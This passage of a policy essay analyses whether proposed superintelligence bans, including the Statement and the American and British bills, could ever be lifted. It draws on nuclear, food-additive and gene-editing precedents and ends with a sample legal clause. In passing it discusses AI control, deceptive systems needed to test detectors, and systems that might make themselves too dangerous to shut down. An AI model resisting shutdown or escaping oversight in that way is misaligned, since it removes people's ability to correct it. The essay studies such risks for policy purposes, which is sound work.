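If the law forbids the necessary experiments, scientists would largely agree on what to do next. Suppose researchers invent a detector for AI systems that deceive people. To find out how well it works, they need a system that is very good at deceiving people, which the law forbids them to train. The certifier would see detailed proposals, refused permits and researchers moving abroad.

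A certifier can ask optimists and sceptics to write down in advance which experiment would change their minds. If the experiment is legal, someone should run it. If both sides name the same illegal experiment, the ban may be preventing the consensus that would lift it. If the sceptics can't name any result that would persuade them, either nobody can show that a system is under control or these sceptics wouldn't accept any evidence.

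It is harder to tell whether control is impossible or just impossible to demonstrate, because a working method that nobody can confirm looks much like one that doesn't work. A sound impossibility proof that covered the proposed systems would settle the question. Decades of failure would be weaker evidence, especially if the law had restricted what researchers could try.

Some invented figures show why. Leave aside the case in which control is possible but nobody can show it. Suppose a certifier starts with a 50% chance that control is impossible and thinks that, if it is possible, researchers have a 5% chance of demonstrating it each year. If control is possible, the chance of 30 years without success is 0.95³⁰, or about 21.5%. If it is impossible, the chance is 100%. So after 30 years without success:

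chance that control is impossible = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.215) ≈ 82%

If the law forbids the most useful experiments and so reduces the yearly chance of success to 0.5%, the same 30 years of failure would raise the estimated probability that control is impossible only from 50% to 54%. If the law forbade every experiment that could succeed, the estimate would stay at 50%. A certifier should therefore check what the law forbids before treating decades of failure as evidence that control is impossible.

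The ban should still not allow every experiment, because some might require a real superintelligence. If control is impossible, such an experiment could cause the disaster the ban is meant to prevent. Researchers would have to learn what they could from weaker systems.

### If scientists agree that control is impossible

Scientists might also reach a consensus that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Under the Statement, the ban can be lifted only once scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, so it would stay in place, just as it would if scientists were still arguing. Nobody would have to announce that the condition had become impossible to meet, and the Statement has no provision for what should happen next.

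If scientists agreed that superintelligence could not be controlled, people would lose their main reason for waiting. Some supporters of the ban would want to make it openly permanent. Others might first want to know how dangerous an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, since losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that most people wanted to wait for scientists to agree, but it did not show which choice they would prefer if scientists agreed that control was impossible.

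Scientists could also agree that control is impossible and be wrong, as many physicists were about hidden variables. Those who declare control impossible should therefore say which designs they mean and which premises they rely on, so that a later inventor knows what to challenge.

### A ban or a safety requirement

Russell describes the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He is right about what it asks for, but its effect depends on whether anyone can provide the safety measures it demands. If a city admitted only cars that could never break down, its safety requirement would in effect ban cars. Russell co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, so he presumably thinks developers could meet a demanding standard.

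Among the Statement's named critics, Dean Ball comes closest to calling it a disguised permanent ban. He thinks it demands proof of safety but would not allow the research needed to find that proof. Mowshowitz and Tegmark have a good answer to the complaint that the standard is too strict, since both would accept a low enough risk. Ball's worry about research is harder to answer because it depends on which experiments a law would forbid.

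Other people, including Yampolskiy, would accept a permanent ban if control proved impossible. The Bishop of Hereford took a similar position when the UK House of Lords debated an international moratorium on 29 January 2026. He said it was hard to see how an algorithm could capture wisdom and love, then called for a moratorium until people can build these qualities into machines and shut them down safely (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a moratorium may never end, and scientists would have no obvious way to judge whether a machine had love.

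Other peers moved between temporary and permanent bans within a single speech. Baroness Foster described the Statement as a prohibition "until there is scientific and public consensus", but she did not repeat that condition when she later asked the minister to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence. Lord Clement-Jones supported a prohibition until scientists agree on how to develop superintelligence safely. He also said that once a system surpasses human intelligence in every domain, people "will have lost the ability to control it at all". If so, his condition can never be met. Lord Hunt, who had asked for the debate, wanted development to proceed "only in a safe and controllable manner", which assumes that superintelligence can be controlled.

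The sceptics mostly worried about enforcement. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce a moratorium, and Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence while Britain held back. No speaker asked how long a moratorium should last if control turned out to be impossible. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, mentioned a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI in line with human values, but did not commit the government to a moratorium.

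### The American bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want an openly permanent ban. A March 2026 draft bill from Sanders's office for a moratorium on new AI data centres quoted the Statement's conditional wording (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). But the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Casar introduced on 23 September, has no such condition. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI temporarily.

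According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would cover systems whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. This condition is much easier to judge than scientific consensus, because anyone can see whether the department exists and has published its rules. The pause could still last for decades if Congress refused to fund the department, but everyone would know why.

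Not all of the bill's supporters give reasons for a permanent ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Both could equally support a ban that ends when people learn how to build superintelligence safely.

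The sponsors' own case has a similar gap. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to make AI companies keep their promises. But those promises were conditional. OpenAI, for example, had said it would halt development if its technology outpaced its ability to operate safely, unless safeguards were in place. That promise supports a pause until the safeguards exist. To justify a permanent ban, the sponsors would also have to argue that the safeguards will never exist, or that people should not want superintelligence even with them.

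The definition of superintelligence also differs from the Statement's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill later that month, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed humans across most domains. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. The permanent ban might therefore cover an AI that was slightly better than an average person at most things, which would fall far short of the Statement's definition.

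A ban could also stop some of the research needed to make AI controllable. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Researchers testing a deception detector would need a system that can deceive humans. Read literally, this further ban might even cover some existing AI agents, which can rewrite the software that runs them.

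A permanent law lasts only until legislators repeal it, as Landes points out. Congress could end this ban without scientific consensus, perhaps because a rival country was ahead. So a permanent ban could end sooner than one that lawmakers kept until scientists agreed. Calling a ban "permanent" mainly means that nobody has promised to lift it once superintelligence is safe.

Landes reports that in November both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee. They will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. Sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers, according to Landes. Even some people who worry about superintelligence have reservations about the bill. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted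 "a more measured approach".

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same definition from the bill Sobel introduced.

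Human-level intelligence isn't part of this definition. A program that could only break into computer networks might count as a superintelligence if it could disable police and army communications, while a system that outperformed everyone at every cognitive task might not count if it had no way to defeat the authorities.

The draft has no clause for lifting the ban, though it sets time limits on other powers. For example, a minister's emergency order to stop work on a dangerous system can last at most six months, and to renew it the minister must review it and give Parliament reasons. The draft does not require a similar review of the main ban.

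A developer could not defend itself by pointing to the expected benefits or to voluntary safety arrangements. When deciding whether a developer was reckless, a court would also have to ignore extra precautions, such as an effective off switch, that were meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one. The court could consider such precautions when choosing a sentence, which could be as long as life in prison.

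Several provisions would also make it harder for scientists to find out whether control is possible. They would make it a crime to try to improve an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks or to manipulate people into serious harm, even as part of research with another purpose. They would also criminalise letting AI systems do a substantial part of AI research on their own, including designing tests for other AI systems, which could prevent people from using AI to speed up safety research. Such AI-run research would be legal if a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage. Mathematical proofs and most studies of existing models could continue.

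Inspectors could test dangerous systems themselves, but the minister could publish only general conclusions. Keeping the tests secret would stop developers from training systems to pass them. But outside scientists couldn't judge the evidence, so even a successful method of control might not produce a consensus.

The draft also outlines an international agreement, which the minister would have to seek. It would ban superintelligence worldwide, restrict the computing power and skills that lead to it, provide for inspections, and encourage more countries to join. The outline has no provision for ending the ban if scientists find a safe method. The British Parliament could repeal its own law, but it couldn't release other countries from a treaty.

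None of this is likely to become law soon. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government opposed it. Bills from individual members rarely pass without government support. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security.

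| | Statement | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating human authorities |
| What would end the ban? | At least scientific consensus and strong public support | A new act of Congress | A new act of Parliament |
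| Would it help to show that people control the system? | Yes, because control is part of the condition | No, if the system is capable enough to be covered | Only if courts judged its power with its safeguards in place |

### Permanent by definition

The British draft leaves some doubt about whether a well-controlled system would be a superintelligence. Suppose a system could defeat the police if it were free, but its safeguards reliably prevent this. A court that judged the system with its safeguards in place might decide that it cannot defeat the authorities and so isn't a superintelligence. If the court judged the system without the safeguards, the ban would apply however good they were. The rule about ignoring precautions suggests the drafters intended the second interpretation.

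ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* goes further in defining superintelligence by people's inability to control it. The proposal describes a change to another British bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Under this definition, a system that people can reliably oversee isn't a superintelligence, because it can't escape human oversight. Nobody could ever build a superintelligence that people reliably oversee, but only because of how the proposal defines the word.

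A ban on AI systems that can't be controlled needs no clause for lifting it, just as a ban on selling poisonous mushrooms doesn't. If scientists discover that a mushroom is harmless, the ban never applied to it. Casar's call to ban "AI systems too powerful to control" works the same way. Someone could support it forever and still hope for a superintelligence, as the Statement defines it, that people can control.

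These definitions don't make the evidence any easier to find. Officials would have to decide whether a very capable system is a superintelligence, rather than whether a superintelligence is controllable, and they would need the same evidence. The burden of proof might change, though. Under the Statement, the ban stays until scientists are convinced, whereas in a British criminal trial, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the developer had broken the law. The draft makes this easier by presuming a substantial risk if the developer's work materially improved one of the listed dangerous skills.

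The main danger is that people will mistake a claim that is true by definition for an empirical finding. Sobel told Parliament that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", which is a claim about present knowledge. He then called superintelligence "a force so uncontrollable" that it would endanger national security, which sounds like a fact about every such system. A certifier can check for this mistake by replacing "superintelligence" with the Statement's definition. The claim then becomes "Nobody can control a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which may be true but needs evidence, unlike "Nobody can control a system that escapes control", which is true by definition.

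A government can also commit itself to a permanent ban without saying so. After Burnham's government refused to support Sobel's bill, 10 Downing Street published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Burnham calls for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Developers could meet this safety requirement if people can control superintelligence. If people can't, the principle rules out superintelligence for as long as it lasts.

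## Drafting the condition so that permanence is a decision

Legislators have passed bans with demanding conditions before, and some of those conditions have gone unmet for decades. Anyone drafting a condition for superintelligence can learn from those bans.

### Nuclear power in California

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until there was a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. This condition is much more precise than the Statement's. Its text, in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), requires the state's Energy Commission to find that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposal exists and that the federal government has approved it. The text defines disposal and doesn't require a disposal site to be open yet. Either house of the state legislature can reject the finding within 100 legislative days, but must give reasons. The commission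 must then reconsider, and if it reaches the same finding, only a new law passed by both houses can block it.

The commission has never made the finding, according to *AB 2647* (Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026). California and its power companies couldn't meet the condition by themselves, because it depended on the federal government. Congress picked Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the disposal site, but the project ran into political opposition and technical, legal and management problems. The *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (Office of Representative Mike Levin, 2026) says the government abandoned the site without an alternative. So the condition has gone unmet for 50 years, although nobody has proved that permanent disposal is impossible.

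Two power companies sued over California's nuclear ban in 1978, and one had already spent at least $10 million on plans for a plant. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983. Under its ruling, published by FindLaw, only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but a state may decide that nuclear plants are a bad investment while nobody knows what their waste will cost. California said its purpose was economic, and the justices chose not to look for another motive. Many of the ban's defenders today also talk about safety, which makes it harder to say when the ban has served its purpose. A legislature that bans superintelligence should therefore write down its reasons for the ban.

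The ban also discouraged people from studying whether to keep it. Lisa Calderon, a state assembly member, says that in 2021 state agencies left nuclear power out of their models of California's future electricity supply because of the ban. Her 2026 bill originally exempted any reactor design with a federal licence, but Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reports that it was amended to require a study instead, days before its first committee hearing. The governor signed it on 30 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), keeps the ban but requires the Energy Commission to assess new nuclear power by 1 January 2028 and recommend changes to the law. It also lets agencies evaluate nuclear power "notwithstanding" the ban.

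### Repeal in Wisconsin and New Jersey

Wisconsin had a stricter rule from 1983. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *2015 Wisconsin Act 344*, a new nuclear plant required an available site with room for all the waste from the state's nuclear plants, and it had to be a better deal for customers than the alternatives. The state repealed both requirements in April 2016, although no permanent site had opened. According to Hamilton Consulting, supporters of repeal cited cheaper reactors, better ways to store waste and federal environmental rules.

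New Jersey lifted a similar ban in April 2026, after 40 years. In WHYY's *New Jersey looks to nuclear power expansion to tackle affordability crisis*, Governor Mikie Sherrill calls the old requirement "an outdated standard that cannot be met". Officials rarely say openly that a condition cannot be met, and Sherrill did so while removing it.

In both states, legislators decided that they no longer needed the condition. California may be moving the same way. Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that lawmakers there now worry much less about storing waste than about meeting clean-energy goals.

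### Cancer-causing food additives

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. It also covered some pesticide residues in processed food, mainly where processing concentrated them, as when ketchup contained more of a pesticide than raw tomatoes. Environmental Working Group's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* estimates that the clause applied to perhaps 80 of the 8,000 pesticide uses on food.

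The wording stayed the same, but the rule became stricter as science improved. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* explains that scientists found more pesticides that caused cancer in animals, and detected small residues of pesticides they had thought left none. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then felt bound to refuse new pesticides that were probably safer than those already on sale. It couldn't easily withdraw the older ones, because it first had to prove they posed an "unreasonable risk".

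In 1988 the EPA announced that it would allow negligible risks. Environmentalists sued, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the clause had no exception for trivial risks, according to LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly*. The EPA prepared to withdraw many common pesticides. Earlier attempts to change the clause had failed, the Cato Institute writes, but now food companies faced losing fungicides they depended on and asked Congress for help.

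In 1996 Congress replaced the Delaney Clause's zero-risk standard for pesticide residues with "a reasonable certainty of no harm." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, Congress did not repeal the clause, which still applied to other food additives. A ban on superintelligence that demanded zero risk could tighten as the clause did, because better tests could find faults in systems that had passed earlier ones.

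### Heritable gene editing

The closest precedent to the Statement also asked for consensus. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers didn't say how anyone would measure consensus or who would declare it.

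In November 2018, just before the second summit, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had since been born. The organisers condemned his work and said that trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define a path towards them. Their new list of requirements included independent oversight and a compelling medical need, but not broad societal consensus. The third summit, in 2023, concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable because nobody had met the necessary safety standards or set up rules to govern it. Its organisers wanted public debate to continue but did not restore consensus as a formal condition.

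Some scientists and ethicists wanted to keep the condition. In 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and others called in *Nature* for a fixed-term ban of perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if, among other things, that use had broad societal consensus. The proposal at least made the country's own authorities responsible for judging whether that consensus existed.

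The summit statements were not laws, so their organisers could drop a condition without a vote. The Statement has no legal force either. If a legislature copied the Statement's wording into law, it would at least have to vote to remove it.

### A number in place of "safely"

A drafter who wants to avoid the Delaney problem can replace "safely" with a limit above zero. A phrase such as "reasonable certainty of no harm" lets regulators adapt as they learn more, but it also lets them loosen or tighten the standard without a vote. With a numerical limit, everyone can see how much risk the legislature has accepted, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from a superintelligence, and few politicians would want to defend a stated chance of human extinction.

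A number can also make a ban permanent without anyone noticing. Suppose that the law allows a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and that the chance is 20% if the developers' safety argument is flawed, as in the earlier worked example. The certifier could then accept at most a 0.05% chance of a flaw:

0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001

That means it would need to be 99.95% confident in the argument. Barrett and colleagues doubted that developers could easily reach even 95% for one part of a much more modest safety case. A confidence of 95% would be enough if the limit were 1%, or if separate safeguards reduced the 20% to 0.2% under the stricter limit. Legislators should see this arithmetic before they choose a limit, because the limit partly determines whether the ban can end.

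### What "controllably" means, and who has to agree

The law could define "controllably" to mean that people can shut down and correct the finished system, so that developers would know what they had to build and critics would know what to challenge. California's definition of disposal settles similar questions in advance. For example, it allows a method to count as permanent even if people could later retrieve the waste.

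A system could meet the definition but defeat its purpose, for example by making itself too dangerous to switch off. The drafter can add a condition like Carey and Everitt's, that shutting the system down must not cause serious harm, but there will be other ways to defeat the purpose that nobody has thought of. Giving the certifier a general power to refuse such systems would cover them, but it would also bring back some of the vagueness that the definition was supposed to remove.

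"Broad scientific consensus" needs a definition too, or it may fail as the gene editors' "broad societal consensus" did. A law could require nine members of a panel of twelve scientists to agree. The outcome would then depend heavily on who chose the panel. A minister could get a consensus by appointing ten optimists, while four members who would never accept any evidence could keep the ban in place forever. Independent scientific academies could appoint the members and ask each candidate to publish in advance what evidence would change their mind.

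### Lifting by class, and permitting research

The law should let the certifier approve one class of system at a time, because superintelligent question-answerers might meet the condition even if agents never could. The objection is that people could turn an approved question-answerer into an agent, so an approval would also have to prevent that.

Lifting a ban for a class that another body approves is also risky, because the safety of that class then depends on that body's standards. The first version of Calderon's bill would have lifted California's ban for federally licensed reactor designs. Davis Vanguard reports that opponents complained that the federal government was weakening nuclear safety oversight and had directed the regulator to speed up licensing.

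The law also needs to permit research explicitly. California's nuclear ban never prohibited computer modelling, but agencies still left nuclear power out of their models of the electricity supply. Safety researchers may be even more cautious if a mistake could send them to prison. But a company could call almost any project safety research, and an experiment on a deceptive model might also teach the company how to build a more capable one. Licences for particular experiments would reduce these risks better than a general exemption, though they would slow research.

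### Reviews, and a duty to report

A review every few years would make somebody ask whether the condition still makes sense. A sunset clause, under which the ban expires unless legislators renew it, is riskier because a deadlocked legislature could allow superintelligence by failing to renew the ban.

A review can still be badly designed. Opponents of Calderon's bill argued that its study would be biased and too rushed, and legislators later extended the deadline and added an analysis of security costs. Much of the study is still about whether nuclear power would be useful. A review of a superintelligence ban should assess the expected benefits separately from whether anyone can meet the condition, because large benefits may make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

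California's law specifies what the commission must do if it finds that the condition has been met, but doesn't require a report if the commission concludes that nobody will ever meet it, so the ban continues. A superintelligence law could require that report and make the legislature respond. Legislators could then openly make the ban permanent, as the sponsors of the American bill want to do now.

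This duty has two weaknesses. A certifier may never feel sure enough to call a condition unmeetable, so the law should require an estimate of the probability that it can't be met. People may also treat the report as a reason to lift the ban, as Sherrill did in New Jersey. A waste rule that nobody can meet may be a bad rule, but if nobody can meet a control condition because superintelligence is uncontrollable, that is the strongest reason to keep the ban. The law should keep the ban in force while legislators decide.

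### Pressure to lift too early

Supporters of a ban can object that all these provisions help people who want to end it. Lobbyists can bargain over a number, stretch the definition of a class, and prepare for a scheduled review. A research licence lets companies spend money on systems they will later want to sell.

The objection is serious because the pressure will be much greater than it was for nuclear power. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate the original agreement to close California's last nuclear plant, says no power company in the state has had "the slightest interest" in building another. Several AI companies, by contrast, badly want to build superintelligence. A new reactor also needs a federal safety licence after a state lifts its ban, whereas a superintelligence might face no second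 check.

But leaving these provisions out doesn't remove the pressure. Legislators in Wisconsin and New Jersey ended their bans even though nobody had met the rigid original conditions, and the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* quotes a fact sheet from Calderon's office saying that at least five states have repealed or changed such bans. A better protection is to make the ban harder to lift than to keep, by requiring a published case, a delay and a separate vote. Someone who thinks no evidence could justify lifting the ban should ask for a permanent one, since a condition would mislead people about what they were supporting.

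### A sample clause

The figures in this clause are examples, and "superintelligence" has the Statement's meaning.

1. Nobody may develop a superintelligence unless it belongs to an approved class.
2. The certifier may propose a class for approval only if it finds that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe is below 0.01%. This figure must count every copy over its whole life and include the chance that the safety argument is wrong.
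3. The certifier must also find that officials named in law can shut down and correct every system in the class at any time without causing serious harm. At least nine members of an independent panel of twelve scientists must agree with both findings.
4. A proposal takes effect only if the legislature votes for it, at least six months after the certifier publishes its evidence.
5. The certifier may license contained experiments on systems that fall short of superintelligence, if they would help to show whether anyone can meet these conditions. It must publish a list of the experiments it refuses, with reasons.
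6. Every five years the certifier must estimate, for each class, the chance that nobody will ever meet the conditions under the present law, and explain why.
7. If that estimate is above 80%, the legislature must vote within a year on whether to make the ban on that class permanent, change the law or leave it alone. The ban continues unless the legislature votes to lift it.

The panel replaces "broad scientific consensus", and the legislature's vote replaces "strong public support". That vote measures public support imperfectly, so a country could add a referendum.

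### Testing the clause

Suppose first that nobody can control a superintelligence. The earlier example assumed a 50% starting chance that control is impossible and, if it is possible, a 5% chance of success each year. With those figures, the certifier's estimate of the chance that control is impossible would pass 80% after 28 years without success, so the report in year 30 would trigger a vote. If restrictions on research cut the yearly chance of success to 0.5%, the first report to trigger a vote would come in year 280. The research licences in paragraph 5 therefore strongly affect whether anyone now alive would get to make the decision.

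If control is possible but nobody can show it, the certifier might mistake this for the first case. The mistake wouldn't change its report, because under paragraph 6 it reports only whether anyone will meet the conditions, which include convincing nine scientists. The legislature would have a harder choice, since it might be forbidding a system that works. It could accept weaker evidence, but it would have to vote to do so.

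The clause works best when the law forbids the experiments that researchers need. The list of refusals would show this within a few years, and the certifier could give a high estimate without waiting for decades of failure. Legislators could then permit an experiment that was too tightly restricted. If the only useful experiment required a real superintelligence, they would probably refuse, and the ban would be permanent by their choice.

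The weakest part of the clause is the duty to vote, because a legislature can ignore a deadline. US law required the federal government to start taking away nuclear waste by 1998, and the waste is still at power plants. If legislators ignored paragraph 7, the ban on superintelligence would continue by default, much as it would under the Statement. But the certifier's estimate would be public, and voters could see that the decision was overdue.
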